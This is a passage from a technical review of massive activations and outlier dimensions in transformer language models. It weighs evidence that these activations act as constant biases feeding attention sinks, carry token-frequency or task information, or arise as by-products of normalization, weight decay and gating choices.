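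Replacing the massive activations with their average values leaves them where the model put them. In LLaMA2-7B, the input affects where the second pair occurs and whether it occurs at all. The experiment therefore shows that the size of the activations carries no information the model needs, but it doesn't test whether their location does.

### A constant term in the output of attention

Sun, Chen and colleagues looked at the attention blocks to find out what the constants do. From layer 3 of LLaMA2-7B onwards, just after the massive activations appear, most attention goes to the two tokens that have them. The attention scores before the softmax are mostly negative between ordinary tokens and slightly positive towards these two. Because the softmax exponentiates the scores, a modest gap is enough to concentrate attention on them. For example, a token with a score of 1 gets about 55 times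 the weight of one with a score of −3.

The team then split each attention output into two sums. Let C be the set of tokens with massive activations, pᵢᵏ the weight that token k gives to token i, and vᵢ the value vector of token i. Then

Attentionₖ = Σ_{i∈C} pᵢᵏ vᵢ + Σ_{i∉C} pᵢᵏ vᵢ

For the prompt "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", C contains "Summer" and the first period. The first sum was nearly the same vector for every token k. The team found the same in four other prompts at layers 3, 15 and 30. Each layer had its own vector, which hardly changed from prompt to prompt. Attention therefore adds almost the same vector to every token, whatever the text, as an additive bias would. The evidence for this step is a set of plots for five short prompts in one model.

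If massive activations supply a constant key and value, a network that gets a constant key and value directly should have no use for them. Sun, Chen and colleagues tested this prediction by changing the attention formula to

softmax(Q [Kᵀ k′] / √d) [V; v′ᵀ]

where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all tokens, d is the width of the head, and k′ and v′ are one extra key and one extra value. Training sets k′ and v′ separately for each head. Every token can attend to this extra entry, which belongs to no token in the text.

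They trained three versions of GPT-2 on about two billion tokens each: a standard one, one with a learnable sink token in front of every text, and one with the extra keys and values. All three finished with the same validation score, 3.04. (The team labels this perplexity, but it is more plausibly a loss, which would make the perplexity about 21.) The standard model and the model with the sink token developed massive activations. The model with the extra keys and values did not, and its largest activations grew only gradually with depth.

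A sink token starts as an ordinary vector at the bottom of the network, and each layer still has to derive a key and a value from whatever that vector has become. The extra entries provide both directly in every layer. The sink token's failure therefore fits the idea that massive activations turn a token into a source of fixed keys and values.

In the modified GPT-2, most attention goes to k′, even in the first layer, so the concentration of attention has moved to the new entry. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, overstates the result when it reports that the sinks disappear along with the massive activations and takes the experiment as confirmation that attention sinks are an implicit bias. When Owen and colleagues trained GPT-2 on 50 billion tokens, the extra keys and values again reduced the massive activations but still attracted much of the attention. The model also did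 worse throughout training on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion.

Supplying the constant through extra keys and values was not enough to prevent massive activations in a different architecture. Owen and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter Llama-style model on 100 billion tokens. Its largest activation was 1,416 without the extra keys and values and 1,512 with them, and average accuracy on seven benchmarks fell from 50.3% to 49.6%. Attention went to the extra entry from layer 3 to layer 6 and then returned to the BOS token. Sun, Chen and colleagues had warned that they had the resources to test only a small GPT-2. A missing constant is still a good explanation of why massive activations form in that model.

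### How an MLP block produces the constant

Whatever the reason they form, a value near 2,557 has to come from somewhere, and it has to come out nearly the same for every text. Sun, Canziani and colleagues worked out how this happens, mainly in LLaMA2-7B. They start from the early MLP block that adds the massive activations to the residual stream. For the tokens concerned, they found that SiLU returns its input almost unchanged. With SiLU out of the way, a neuron simply multiplies two weighted sums of the block's input x, and the block's output in residual dimension k becomes

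F(x)ₖ ≈ Σᵢ W_down[k,i] · (gᵢ·x) · (uᵢ·x)

where gᵢ and uᵢ are the rows of W_gate and W_up that belong to neuron i. Every term contains products of two input coordinates. One can therefore collect all the weights in a symmetric matrix Sₖ, which holds a coefficient for every such product, and write the output as xᵀSₖx.

In most residual dimensions Sₖ is unremarkable. In the dimensions with massive activations its entries are unusually large, and they are large only in the blocks that create or cancel these activations. One eigenvalue λₖ, with its unit eigenvector s, also outweighs all the others, so that

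F(x)ₖ ≈ λₖ (s·x)² = λₖ · d · cos²θ

where d is now the number of residual dimensions and θ is the angle between x and s. The last step holds because a vector has length √d after RMSNorm. Sun, Canziani and colleagues call such a block a directional quadratic amplifier. With d = 4,096, an input in a random direction gives an output of about λₖ on average. If the cosine is 0.1 the output is 41 times λₖ, and if it is 0.9 the output is about 3,300 times λₖ. The same weights therefore produce an ordinary number for nearly all tokens and a huge one for the few whose vectors point along s.

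The matrices for all the affected dimensions share nearly the same s, so an input along s triggers these dimensions together. The ratio between their outputs equals the ratio between their eigenvalues, whatever the input's exact angle to s. This explains why the measured values keep fixed proportions, such as the ratio of about 1.7 in LLaMA2-7B. In LLaMA2-13B the ratio is about 1.62, both for the averages and for the single hidden state with values of 1,264 and 781.

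In the neuron that Mao and colleagues traced in LLaMA-3.2-1B, only one term of the sum seems to matter. If that neuron's two rows also point in nearly the same direction, its output is approximately the square of a single weighted sum. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found nearly parallel rows in LLaMA2-7B, again along with unusually large entries in W_down.

### Why the first token always triggers it

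The amplifier needs an input along s, and the first token provides one in almost every text. Because this token attends only to itself, the whole attention block reduces to one fixed matrix:

Attn(h) = W_VOᵀ h

where h is the token's normalized vector and W_VO combines the value and output matrices of all heads. Training can shape this matrix so that it moves almost any first token towards s. For any later token, the result of attention is a mixture that depends on the preceding words.

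Periods and newlines become almost as isolated as a first token. In the early layers, their embeddings align closely with RMSNorm's learned gains, so they have larger values after normalization than other tokens do. In many heads, each of these tokens then attends mostly to itself, whatever precedes it. The fixed matrix moves it in the same direction as a first token.

Sun, Chen and colleagues had earlier suggested that massive activations appear where they do because those locations are useful. The first token is the only one that every other token can attend to. Delimiters carry little meaning, so little is lost by overwriting them. And if the massive activations appear only after a few layers, the model has time to pass a token's meaning on to other tokens before overwriting it. These suggestions are compatible with the later mechanism, since training might have favoured these tokens for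 such reasons, but neither paper tests this.

### From a huge value to a constant vector

After the amplifier has acted, the huge values persist in the residual sum because later blocks add little to those dimensions. These blocks receive the residual sum only after RMSNorm has rescaled it. Without its learned gains, RMSNorm scales every vector to length √d, which is 64 for d = 4,096, so no coordinate can exceed √d in magnitude.

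A hidden state of LLaMA2-7B has activations with magnitudes of 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477. Sun, Chen and colleagues list them by size and don't state which ones share a token. The constant ratio of about 1.7 suggests that 2,622 and 1,547 belong to one token, and 802 and 477 to the other. The signs come from the averages, where the value with the smaller magnitude in the pair is negative.

At the token with 2,622 and −1,547, the length of the vector is

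√(2622² + 1547²) ≈ 3044

Multiplying by 64/3044 gives about 55 and −33, as in the earlier example, and turns each 0.2 into about 0.004. At the other token, 802 and −477 give a length of about 933. Multiplying by 64/933 again gives about 55 and −33, and turns each 0.2 into about 0.014. The massive activations at the two tokens differ by a factor of more than three before normalization and are nearly identical after it.

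The same arithmetic shows why a spread of 141 does no harm. If both large values at a token rise by 5.5%, the length also rises by 5.5%, and the results stay at 55 and −33. Only a change in the ratio of the two large values would affect the next block.

Real vectors follow this pattern less exactly than the example does. The fifth-largest magnitude in that hidden state is 156.9, which would be about 3.3 after normalization if it belonged to the token with 2,622. But Sun, Canziani and colleagues measured the same tendency in LLaMA2-7B, where the vectors of tokens with massive activations point in various directions before the amplifying block and in almost exactly the same direction after it.

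Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Spikes in LLMs are Bias Vectors*, argue that this vector is the real constant and that the huge values are an intermediate step in making it. In LLaMA2-7B, the variance of the normalized vector's coordinates across texts was around 1 for ordinary tokens. For tokens with massive activations it was around 0.0001, and it stayed that low from layer 2 to layer 30. LLaMA2-7B has two such vectors that are almost the same, each with a negative spike near dimension 1400 and a positive one near 2600. These must be dimensions 1415 and 2533, and finding both spikes in each vector supports the pairing above. Mistral-7B has three such vectors, which differ visibly.

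LLaMA2-7B cancels the huge values in a single late block, while Qwen2.5 14B does so in four of its last seven blocks. These blocks also have the large quadratic coefficients, so the cancellation appears to rely on the same kind of amplifier. After the cancellation, the variance of these tokens in LLaMA2-7B rises to the level of ordinary tokens. The small coordinates were in the running sum throughout, but normalization had shrunk them too much for the blocks in between to make much use of them.

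### Constant keys that attract attention

If only two coordinates of a token's normalized vector are large, only two rows of a head's key matrix W_K have much effect on the token's key. For LLaMA2-7B this gives

key ≈ 55 · w₂₅₃₃ − 33 · w₁₄₁₅

where wⱼ is the row of W_K for dimension j. Everything on the right is fixed once training ends, so the key is nearly the same in every text. The same holds for the value vector, with rows of the value matrix.

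A constant key does not always attract attention. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that in some heads the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to this key than to the keys of other ordinary tokens, and these heads develop a sink. In other heads the queries lie no closer to it, and attention follows the content of the text. Chen and colleagues measured the similarities in LLaMA2-7B and found that ordinary queries have an average cosine similarity of about 0.50 with the constant key and about −0.20 with ordinary keys. This agrees with the attention scores that Sun, Chen and colleagues had reported, which were slightly positive for the constant key and mostly negative for ordinary keys.

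The Llama models use rotary position embeddings, which rotate the coordinates of queries and keys in pairs, each pair at its own speed, by an angle proportional to the token's position. A fixed key could therefore match a query at one distance but not at another. Chen and colleagues found that the match relies mainly on slowly rotating pairs. Each head in LLaMA2-7B has 64 pairs, numbered from fast to slow, and the coordinates that contribute most to the sink are around pair 55. With the model's standard settings, that pair turns by about 21 degrees over 1,000 tokens, which reduces a perfect match by only 7%, whereas the fastest pair turns by 57 degrees per token. The two strongest coordinates supply about 75% of the positive part of the score, and in about 80% of cases they belong to the same pair.

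Chen and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the model actively protects the constant, but a weaker interpretation is enough to explain it. Any signal that must be detectable from tokens at every distance would work best in the slow pairs, so training would tend to put it there.

The sink may also begin before the large values appear. In Qwen3-4B, Shi and colleagues see a sink in the same layer whose MLP creates the massive activation, and attention runs before the MLP in that layer. They attribute the sink to a fixed direction that the token's vector has already taken on, which the MLP then amplifies. In that model, the massive activation would strengthen and preserve a constant that had started to form earlier.

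### Replacing the whole token

If the entire vector is constant, it should be possible to stop computing it. Chen and colleagues based a quantization method, InsertQuant, on this idea. They run the model on 64 text samples and store the average keys and values of the tokens with massive activations. At run time, they detect these tokens in the early block and set their neuron activations to zero before W_down, so the huge values never form. In each later layer, they insert the stored keys and values. After the layer where the cancellation normally happens, they also replace each token's residual vector with a stored average, because that layer still adds the opposite values, which no longer have anything to cancel.

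This is a more demanding test than setting a few activations to their averages, because it also removes everything else about these tokens from the middle of the network. At 16-bit precision, the replacement raised LLaMA2-7B's perplexity from 5.47 to 5.48 and left its average accuracy on eight common-sense tests at 62.44%. LLaMA2-70B's perplexity rose from 3.32 to 3.33. Mistral-7B lost a little more, with perplexity rising from 5.32 to 5.35 and accuracy falling from 66.89% to 65.84%. For LLaMA2-7B, all the stored vectors take up less than one megabyte, in a model of 13.5 gigabytes.

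Sun, Chen and colleagues had obtained a similar result with images. Some vision transformers have register tokens, extra learned tokens that correspond to no part of the picture. The researchers who introduced registers thought these tokens collect information about the whole image. Sun, Chen and colleagues replaced every register at every layer with its average over 10,000 images. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-classification test, changed by at most 0.2 percentage points across four model sizes.

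Chen and colleagues conclude that the constant vector has no semantic content. For the middle layers of LLaMA2-7B, their result supports this about as well as an average over ordinary text can. The result is less informative for tokens that had little content to begin with, such as a period, a newline or a BOS token. For the harder case of a meaningful first word, it suggests that other tokens have already received from it any information they use, in the early layers.

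### What the word "bias" leaves out

An ordinary bias adds the same vector to every output, but how much of this constant a later token receives depends on how strongly each head attends to the affected tokens. The constant can affect later tokens only through attention, because MLP blocks and the residual stream treat each token separately. InsertQuant relies on this when it keeps only the affected tokens' keys and values in the middle layers.

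For a head with one sink token, the output at token k is

outputₖ = pₖ · v + (1 − pₖ) · oₖ

where v is the constant value vector, pₖ is the weight that token k gives to the sink, and oₖ is the average of the other value vectors, weighted by their share of the remaining attention. The first term would be a true bias if pₖ were always the same. Sun, Chen and colleagues found it nearly constant across tokens in their plots, but nothing in the formula guarantees this. The weight depends on the query of token k and on the keys of all the other tokens it can attend to.

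The second term may matter more, because the sink's value vector v is close to zero. Chen and colleagues traced this to the value matrix, which shrinks the directions in which the constant vector lies. The bias that attention adds is therefore also close to zero, and the sink mainly multiplies everything else by 1 − pₖ. Suppose one token gives the sink 95% of its attention and another gives it 40%. The contribution from the other positions is then multiplied by 0.05 for the first token and 0.6 for the second, a twelvefold difference, even though the sink's key and value are the same in both cases.

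The variants of GPT-2 in which massive activations did *not* disappear support the same conclusion. In one, Sun, Chen and colleagues added a learned constant v′, an ordinary bias term, to the output of attention. In another, they added a learned amount to the attention score of each pair of positions, and in a third, an extra entry whose key and value were both fixed at zero. Massive activations disappeared only in the version with a learned key and value. A constant in the output leaves the attention weights summing to one over the actual tokens, so a head still can't reduce the total weight it gives them. An entry fixed at zero does allow that, but its score is always zero, so a head can give it more weight only by lowering all its other scores. This would explain why the version with a learned key worked and the others didn't, though all the variants come from one small model.

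Sun, Canziani and colleagues draw a similar distinction. They describe massive activations as implicit parameters of the whole network, and attention sinks as a local mechanism that regulates individual heads in response to the input. Part of their evidence is that models trained with an explicit gate of this kind hardly develop either. Shi and colleagues add that the amount of attention going to the sink is not finely tuned. In their experiments, moderately weakening the sink improved results, while removing it completely made them worse.

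The evidence so far concerns massive activations, which are large at a few tokens. Outlier dimensions, which are large at many tokens, might act as constants more directly. *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that outlier dimensions in the last layer add a constant positive amount to the scores of frequent tokens. That would be an ordinary bias, applied to the model's predictions without passing through attention.

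A massive activation can have a constant value and still have different effects in different tasks. Suppose a head attends strongly to the sink when the model completes the sentence about Anna and Tom, but only weakly when it adds two numbers. Removing the massive activation would then change that head's output by different amounts in the two tasks. Since the massive activation is the same in both, the difference would come from the queries and from the keys of the other tokens.

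## The view that they carry information about tokens and tasks

A component that has the same value in every text can't tell later layers anything about the text. Some researchers argue that at least some outlier dimensions don't fit this description, and that models depend on them because their values change with the input. One can write any activation as

a(x) = μ + δ(x)

where μ is its average over many texts and δ(x) is its deviation from that average on input x. Setting the activation to zero removes both terms, while setting it to its average removes only δ(x). On the bias view, all of the importance lies in μ. On the information view, at least part of it lies in δ(x), which might reflect how common a token is or which answer a task calls for.

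### How common the current token is

Kovaleva and colleagues found that zeroing dimensions 308 and 381 in BERT-base harms some tasks more than others. Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues repeated the experiment over five fine-tuning runs in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* (2022) and found the same pattern.

The team suspected that the dimensions were related to word frequency. They ran BERT-base on Wikipedia text and recorded the magnitude of each dimension at every token and layer. They then computed the Pearson correlation between these magnitudes and each token's frequency in a corpus similar to BERT's training data. The correlation peaked at about 0.5, so frequency accounts for roughly a quarter of the variation at the best layer. Randomly chosen dimensions had far lower correlations. After fine-tuning, the peak fell to 0.3. BERT's special markers at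 the start and end of each input are extremely frequent and could have produced the correlation by themselves, but excluding them didn't change the overall trend.

Frequency explains dimension 381 better than dimension 308. The correlation between 381 and frequency is high in the middle layers, including layers 4 to 6, where zeroing the dimension does the most damage. For 308, the correlation is strong in the early layers and weak in the last ones, but zeroing it harms word prediction most near the end. Puccetti and colleagues found a similar pair in RoBERTa.

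With both dimensions removed, BERT-base filled the gaps in 200,000 sentences with common words more often and rare words less often. In an example from layer 10, most tokens also lost their strong attention to special markers and punctuation. This change resembles the loss of attention sinks in later models, so it doesn't help to decide between the two views.

To test whether token frequency causes the outliers, the team trained a smaller BERT on different versions of the same text. With ordinary text, zeroing the most damaging outlier lowered accuracy on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, from 79.6% to 66.9%. When they replaced many common tokens with random rare ones, zeroing the most damaging outlier lowered accuracy by only 2.4 points, from 76.8%. They acknowledge that the scrambled text also produced a worse model, which may explain part of the difference. A third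 version, with about a tenth as many end-of-sentence markers, complicates the frequency explanation because zeroing its outlier lowered accuracy by 31.8 points, more than with ordinary text. The team also found two outlier dimensions in an image model, and image patches don't come from a vocabulary of common and rare words.

### How common the next token is

A model can also use word frequency to choose its output, since common words are a good guess when nothing better is available. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, looked for outlier dimensions in the last layer of eight models. They gave each model 50,000 passages of 100 words and recorded the final vector from which it predicts the next token. They counted a dimension as an outlier if its median magnitude was among the top 1% of all magnitudes in that layer. The table shows the effect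 of setting these dimensions to zero.

| Model | Outlier dimensions | Accuracy before and after | Distinct tokens predicted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 43.0%, 34.3% | 7,504, 11,116 |
| Mistral-7B | 28 | 46.6%, 41.9% | 6,334, 7,098 |
| Llama-3-8B | 12 | 49.2%, 41.8% | 8,034, 12,030 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 24 | 52.1%, 41.0% | 8,317, 13,320 |
| Qwen-14B | 38 | 49.9%, 32.2% | 8,171, 11,233 |
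| OPT-13B | 4 | 42.7%, 42.5% | 7,911, 9,026 |
| Gemma-9B | 6 | 48.4%, 48.0% | 8,229, 8,539 |
| Stable LM 12B | 23 | 49.4%, 30.2% | 8,029, 1,821 |

Zeroing the same number of random dimensions never changed accuracy by more than 0.1%. In the first five models, removing the outliers lowered accuracy and made the predictions more varied, because the models predicted common words less often. Keeping only the outliers made the models predict common words more often, so their predictions were less varied. With only its 36 outlier dimensions, Pythia-12B predicted just 195 different tokens across 50,000 passages, and predicted "the" for 15,272 of them.

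A model's raw score for a token t is the sum of cᵢuₜᵢ over all dimensions i, where c is the final vector and uₜ is the token's row in the output matrix, so one can add up the outliers' share separately. In Pythia-12B, the 36 outliers add about 5 to the score of a common token such as "the" when the model predicts it, roughly as much as the other 5,084 dimensions together. They add about the same amount to "the" when the model correctly predicts a rarer word such as "States", but the other dimensions then raise the score of "States" enough to make it the highest. Macocco and colleagues conclude that the outliers act "like a constant term" and that the remaining dimensions adjust the scores to context.

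The information view that this evidence supports is thus quite close to the bias view. The outliers hold information about which words are common in the language, but this information seems to be much the same whatever the text. In the formula above, it would sit mostly in μ. Models can also store it as an ordinary parameter. *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (2023) traces a preference for frequent words in BERT and GPT-2 to a bias vector just before the output. In *A Single-Layer Model Can Do Language Modeling* (2026), a small model with a different architecture has an average state that points in almost the same direction for every batch of text, and this direction decodes to the word frequencies of the training data.

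The last-layer outliers aren't strictly constant, however. Across passages, the values of several of them correlate with the frequency of the word the model predicts, and Macocco and colleagues did not test replacing them with their averages. Not every model uses outliers to favor common words, either. In OPT-13B and Gemma-9B, their contributions to the scores nearly cancel out, and Stable LM 12B predicts fewer distinct words without them. In Pythia-12B, the tendency to predict common words also came before the outliers. After 500 training steps, the model already relied heavily on common words, but it had only one outlier dimension, which made no difference to accuracy.

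### Reading an answer from one dimension

The strongest evidence that an outlier dimension can vary with the task comes from fine-tuned models. Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023), in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, trained eight models on five tasks with two possible answers each. They defined an outlier dimension as one whose variance across sentences is at least five times the average. For each model and task they took the dimension ρ with the highest variance and discarded all the others. Their rule gives one answer if

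x_ρ ≤ μ_ρ + ε

and the other answer if not, where μ_ρ is the dimension's average on 500 training sentences. They tried values of ε from −50 to 50 in steps of 0.5, with the inequality in either direction, and kept whichever worked best on training data. The table compares this rule with the full model, first on SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive, and then on average over the five tasks.

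| Model | SST-2, full model and one dimension | Average, full model and one dimension |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 91.77%, 91.69% | 81.90%, 79.66% |
| ALBERT | 91.90%, 84.32% | 85.38%, 80.13% |
| Pythia-160M | 89.25%, 86.64% | 80.06%, 74.71% |
| Pythia-410M | 94.53%, 92.19% | 84.69%, 75.02% |
| Pythia-70M | 87.30%, 72.62% | 76.23%, 65.84% |
| BERT | 91.86%, 77.58% | 83.58%, 69.43% |
| RoBERTa | 94.35%, 63.85% | 88.17%, 71.21% |
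| DistilBERT | 90.14%, 54.39% | 80.48%, 63.94% |

In GPT-2, a single number does almost as well as the whole vector. That number must vary between inputs, because a constant would give every review the same label. Using a single number works less well in BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, and it can fail on some tasks even in a model where it usually succeeds. On RTE, another test of whether one sentence follows from another, it reduced Pythia-410M's accuracy from 71.88% to 47.66%, below the 50% expected by chance.

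These results show that one can read the answer from the dimension, but not that the model's own classifier depends on it. Rudman and colleagues didn't test that by removing the dimension. They tested every other dimension and could read the answer from many of them too. On a question-answering task, using only BERT's largest outlier lost more than a fifth of the full model's accuracy, but using only its fifth-largest lost just 0.56%. Accuracy also rose with a dimension's variance, as one would expect if the answer accounts for much of the variation in a fine-tuned model's final vector.

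The three largest outliers in GPT-2 were the same before and after fine-tuning, whatever the task. Fine-tuning increased their variance and lowered their average value. A dimension may therefore behave much like a constant in the original model and acquire a task signal during fine-tuning. If so, both views would be right about it, but at different stages of training.

### A constant and a signal in the same dimension

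Roh, Cho and Kim (2026), in *Embracing Anisotropy*, make the bolder claim that massive activations have recognizable meanings even without fine-tuning. They gave Gemma-2-2b-it, a small Google model, exam questions from 57 subjects and ranked its residual dimensions by average magnitude within each subject. They then looked at the tokens where the top dimensions were largest.

Dimension 334 ranked first by magnitude for both biology and mathematics. Averaged over layers, its value was 147.3 at "biology", 148.3 at "lipids" and 146.6 at "mathematics", and the team describes it as a marker of subject and topic. But its value was also 131.3 at "school" and 118.0 at "questions", so much of it doesn't depend on the topic. At the BOS token, the value was 2,043.9 in both the biology questions and the mathematics question. The massive activation in this dimension is therefore as constant as the bias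 view predicts, and any information about the topic lies in the much smaller values at other tokens. Dimension 535 also ranks high for both subjects, with 932.1 at the BOS token and no more than about 15 anywhere else, so ranking by magnitude also selects dimensions that are large only at the BOS token.

Roh and colleagues also tested whether the dimensions matter to particular subjects. Zeroing a subject's fifth-ranked dimension in every layer lowered accuracy by 3.37 points on average, compared with 1.89 points for the fifth-ranked dimension of a randomly chosen other subject. The gap is evidence of some specialization, though zeroing the other subject's dimension still caused a drop more than half as large.

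### Where the two views conflict

The two views mostly describe different things. The evidence for constants concerns single values at one or two tokens, mostly in the middle layers. Shi and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B inputs from several tasks and found that the vector of the token with the massive activation kept the same length and direction, but this result doesn't cover other tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues replaced the massive values with their averages and left the rest of each dimension unchanged. By contrast, Macocco and colleagues found no massive activations in the last layers they studied, and most of their outliers were not outliers in earlier layers.

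*Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) subtracts each dimension's average across tokens and finds that the largest dimension still accounts for about 9% of the remaining variance, and the top five about 19%. Outlier dimensions therefore vary from token to token, but this variation may not depend on the text. A dimension that is 2,600 at the first token and near zero elsewhere has a very large variance across tokens, even if it follows the same pattern in every text. Showing that a dimension carries information about the text requires comparing the same position, or the same kind of token, across different inputs.

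Researchers disagree about whether dimension 381 in BERT's middle layers is important because it tracks word frequency or only as a constant. Replacing it with its average at every token should do harm in the first case and little in the second. Puccetti and colleagues only set it to zero, which can't separate the two explanations. Macocco and colleagues and Roh and colleagues also relied on zeroing.

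The two frequency studies also conflict. Removing outliers makes BERT predict more common words but makes most of the newer models predict fewer. Macocco and colleagues point out that BERT is a different kind of model and that the two teams used different criteria. Which layers are changed may matter too. Zeroing a dimension in every layer of BERT damages most of the computation, which might make the model default to common words. Zeroing only the 36 outlier dimensions in the last layer of Pythia-12B weakens the preference for common words but leaves the earlier computation intact.

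### A signal that every task can use

Knowing which words are common helps a model predict almost any text, so a component whose activation varies with word frequency could score high on unrelated tasks, just as a necessary constant would. Mean ablation can distinguish the two because it leaves a constant in place but removes the variation in a frequency signal.

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, give an example from Pythia 410M, although it involves neurons in the last MLP rather than residual dimensions. They replaced each neuron's activation with its average and measured the change in the model's loss. For some neurons, which they call token frequency neurons, the loss changed noticeably, but it changed less when they prevented the replacement from altering how strongly the output favours common words. The model's predictions stay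 close to general word frequencies when it is uncertain and move away from them when it is confident, so an average activation is too strong in some contexts and too weak in others.

The replacement doesn't always increase the loss. Stolfo and colleagues measured absolute changes in loss, and for one of these neurons the replacement lowered the loss on words that the model had predicted correctly, because the neuron normally reduces the model's confidence. But the output depends on the neuron's variation, so unlike a constant, the neuron would have a nonzero importance score under mean ablation. A component that passes this test can still be useful to every task without being specific to any of them.

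How high such a component scores also depends on the measure of success. Suppose it adds s·f(t) to the score of each token t, where f(t) is higher for more common tokens and s is the strength of the signal in the current context. Its direct effect on the logit difference between "Anna" and "Tom" is

s · (f(Anna) − f(Tom))

which is close to zero if the two names are about equally common. If the researcher measures the model's loss over the whole vocabulary instead, the effect doesn't cancel, because the signal also changes how the names compare with words such as "the". The same frequency signal could then be near the top of one ranking and almost absent from the other.

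## The view that they are by-products of architecture and training

Researchers who regard massive activations as by-products argue that they result from choices such as where the designers put the normalization and how strongly the optimizer shrinks the weights, and that a language model can be just as good without them. These researchers accept that zeroing the activations ruins LLaMA2-7B. But removing them from an existing model can't test the claim, because the later layers have learned to work with them in place. To test it, researchers have to train new models with one choice changed, then check whether the activations still form and whether the predictions get worse.

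### Changing the normalization

Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained Llama-style models with seven billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens, changing one setting at a time. The table gives the perplexity, largest activation, and sink ratio of five of these models. The sink ratio measures how many attention heads have a sink.

| Setting | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
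|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (normalization before each block) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Sandwich normalization | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Sandwich normalization with QKNorm | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |

The standard design normalizes what a block reads but not what it writes. An MLP can therefore add a value in the thousands to the residual stream. Sandwich normalization adds a second RMSNorm at the block's output:

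hᵢ₊₁ = hᵢ + RMSNorm(Fᵢ(RMSNorm(hᵢ)))

With 4,096 residual dimensions and learned gains of 1, a block can then add at most 64 to any coordinate. Reaching 520 would take at least nine blocks, or gains above 1.

The QKNorm variant also normalizes the block's output, but on the input side it normalizes only the queries and keys. The largest activation fell to 92, below the usual threshold of 100. Sun, Canziani and colleagues infer that massive activations form mainly to influence queries and keys. But training may also keep activations small in such a block because the value matrix reads the residual stream at its full size, so a coordinate in the thousands would dominate the value vectors.

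DynamicTanh replaces RMSNorm with a function that squashes each coordinate separately. A large coordinate therefore no longer shrinks the others, and once it reaches the flat part of the function, further growth changes nothing. Owen and colleagues had also found that massive activations don't form with DynamicTanh. The sink ratio nevertheless rose to 61%, so the model still used its first token as a fixed reference point without huge values.

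None of the three changes to normalization made perplexity worse. But the models were trained on far less text than the released Llama models, and perplexity might not reflect abilities that emerge only with longer training. The paper also reports a single perplexity for each setting, with no spread across random seeds, so the difference between 9.8 and 10.1 is weak evidence that sandwich normalization is better. Still, the models did about equally well, which is enough for the by-product view.

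Sinks can also decline while the largest activation grows. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues computed the training loss only at positions 1,024 to 4,096, the sink ratio fell to 13.0% while the largest activation rose tenfold to 38,470. Perplexity stayed at 10.1. They explain the loss of sinks by arguing that sinks help heads ignore distant text, which matters most when a model also has to predict from short contexts. They don't explain the larger activation. If massive activations existed only to create sinks, the largest activation should have shrunk as the sink ratio fell.

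### Weight decay and the choice of block

AdamW, the standard optimizer for language models, applies weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each training step. The MLP that creates massive activations has some unusually large weights in W_down, and without weight decay only the training loss can shrink them.

After RMSNorm, two dominant coordinates have nearly the same values however large they were before, so further growth has almost no effect on the loss. In the run without weight decay, the largest activation was more than three times as large as in the standard run, but the sink ratio and perplexity were both worse. Training the standard model for twice as long improved perplexity to 9.5 and raised the sink ratio to 63.3%, but reduced the largest activation to 1,848.

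A gated MLP can easily amplify a value to a huge size in one step, but large values also form without one. When the team replaced the gated MLP with an older design that uses GELU, a smooth activation function, the largest activation was 3,369 and perplexity was unchanged. They also replaced each MLP with a single linear layer in one run and with more attention in another. The largest activations were then 688 and 637, and they built up over many layers instead of appearing in one. These two models predicted text less well, with perplexities of 12.5 and 10.8.

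### Gates that let a head output nothing

A head's attention weights must sum to one, so a head with nothing useful to contribute still has to attend to something. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, gave heads another way to stay silent. They multiplied the output Y of attention by a gate:

Y′ = Y ⊙ σ(XW)

where X is the current token's normalized vector, W is a learned matrix, and σ is the sigmoid function, which returns a number between 0 and 1. When the gate is near zero, the head adds almost nothing, wherever its attention goes.

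They tested several versions in a mixture-of-experts model with 15 billion parameters, trained on 400 billion tokens. Each activation figure below is the largest value in each layer, averaged over layers.

| Gate | Average gate value | Attention to first token | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.026 |
| On attention output, separate for each head | 0.116 | 4.8% | 94 | 5.761 |
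| On attention output, shared by all heads | 0.271 | 30.1% | 286 | 5.801 |
| On value vectors | 0.221 | 29.7% | 125 | 5.820 |
| On attention output, same for every input | 0.335 | 36.4% | 471 | 5.917 |
| On attention output, limited to 0.5–1 | 0.653 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.900 |

Giving each head its own gate nearly eliminated both the attention sink and the massive activations, and the model predicted text better. Gating the value vectors reduced the activations almost as much but left 29.7% of attention on the first token. Qiu and colleagues conclude that sinks don't require massive activations, which agrees with the normalization experiments.

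The improvement in perplexity has more than one cause. A model whose gate couldn't go below 0.5, and so couldn't silence a head, kept its sink and most of its large activations. Its perplexity still improved by 0.126, almost half of the full gate's 0.265. Qiu and colleagues attribute this part to the gate's non-linearity, which makes the two matrices on either side of it more expressive. Adding query heads with about as many parameters as the full gate helped less, bringing perplexity only to 5.953.

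Large activations may even be harmful. In a 48-layer model with 1.7 billion parameters, doubling the learning rate raised perplexity from 7.42 to 9.20 without the gate, but only from 7.29 to 7.33 with it. Qiu and colleagues suggest that smaller activations reduce rounding errors in 16-bit training. Sandwich normalization also prevented most of the damage at the higher learning rate, which fits that explanation.

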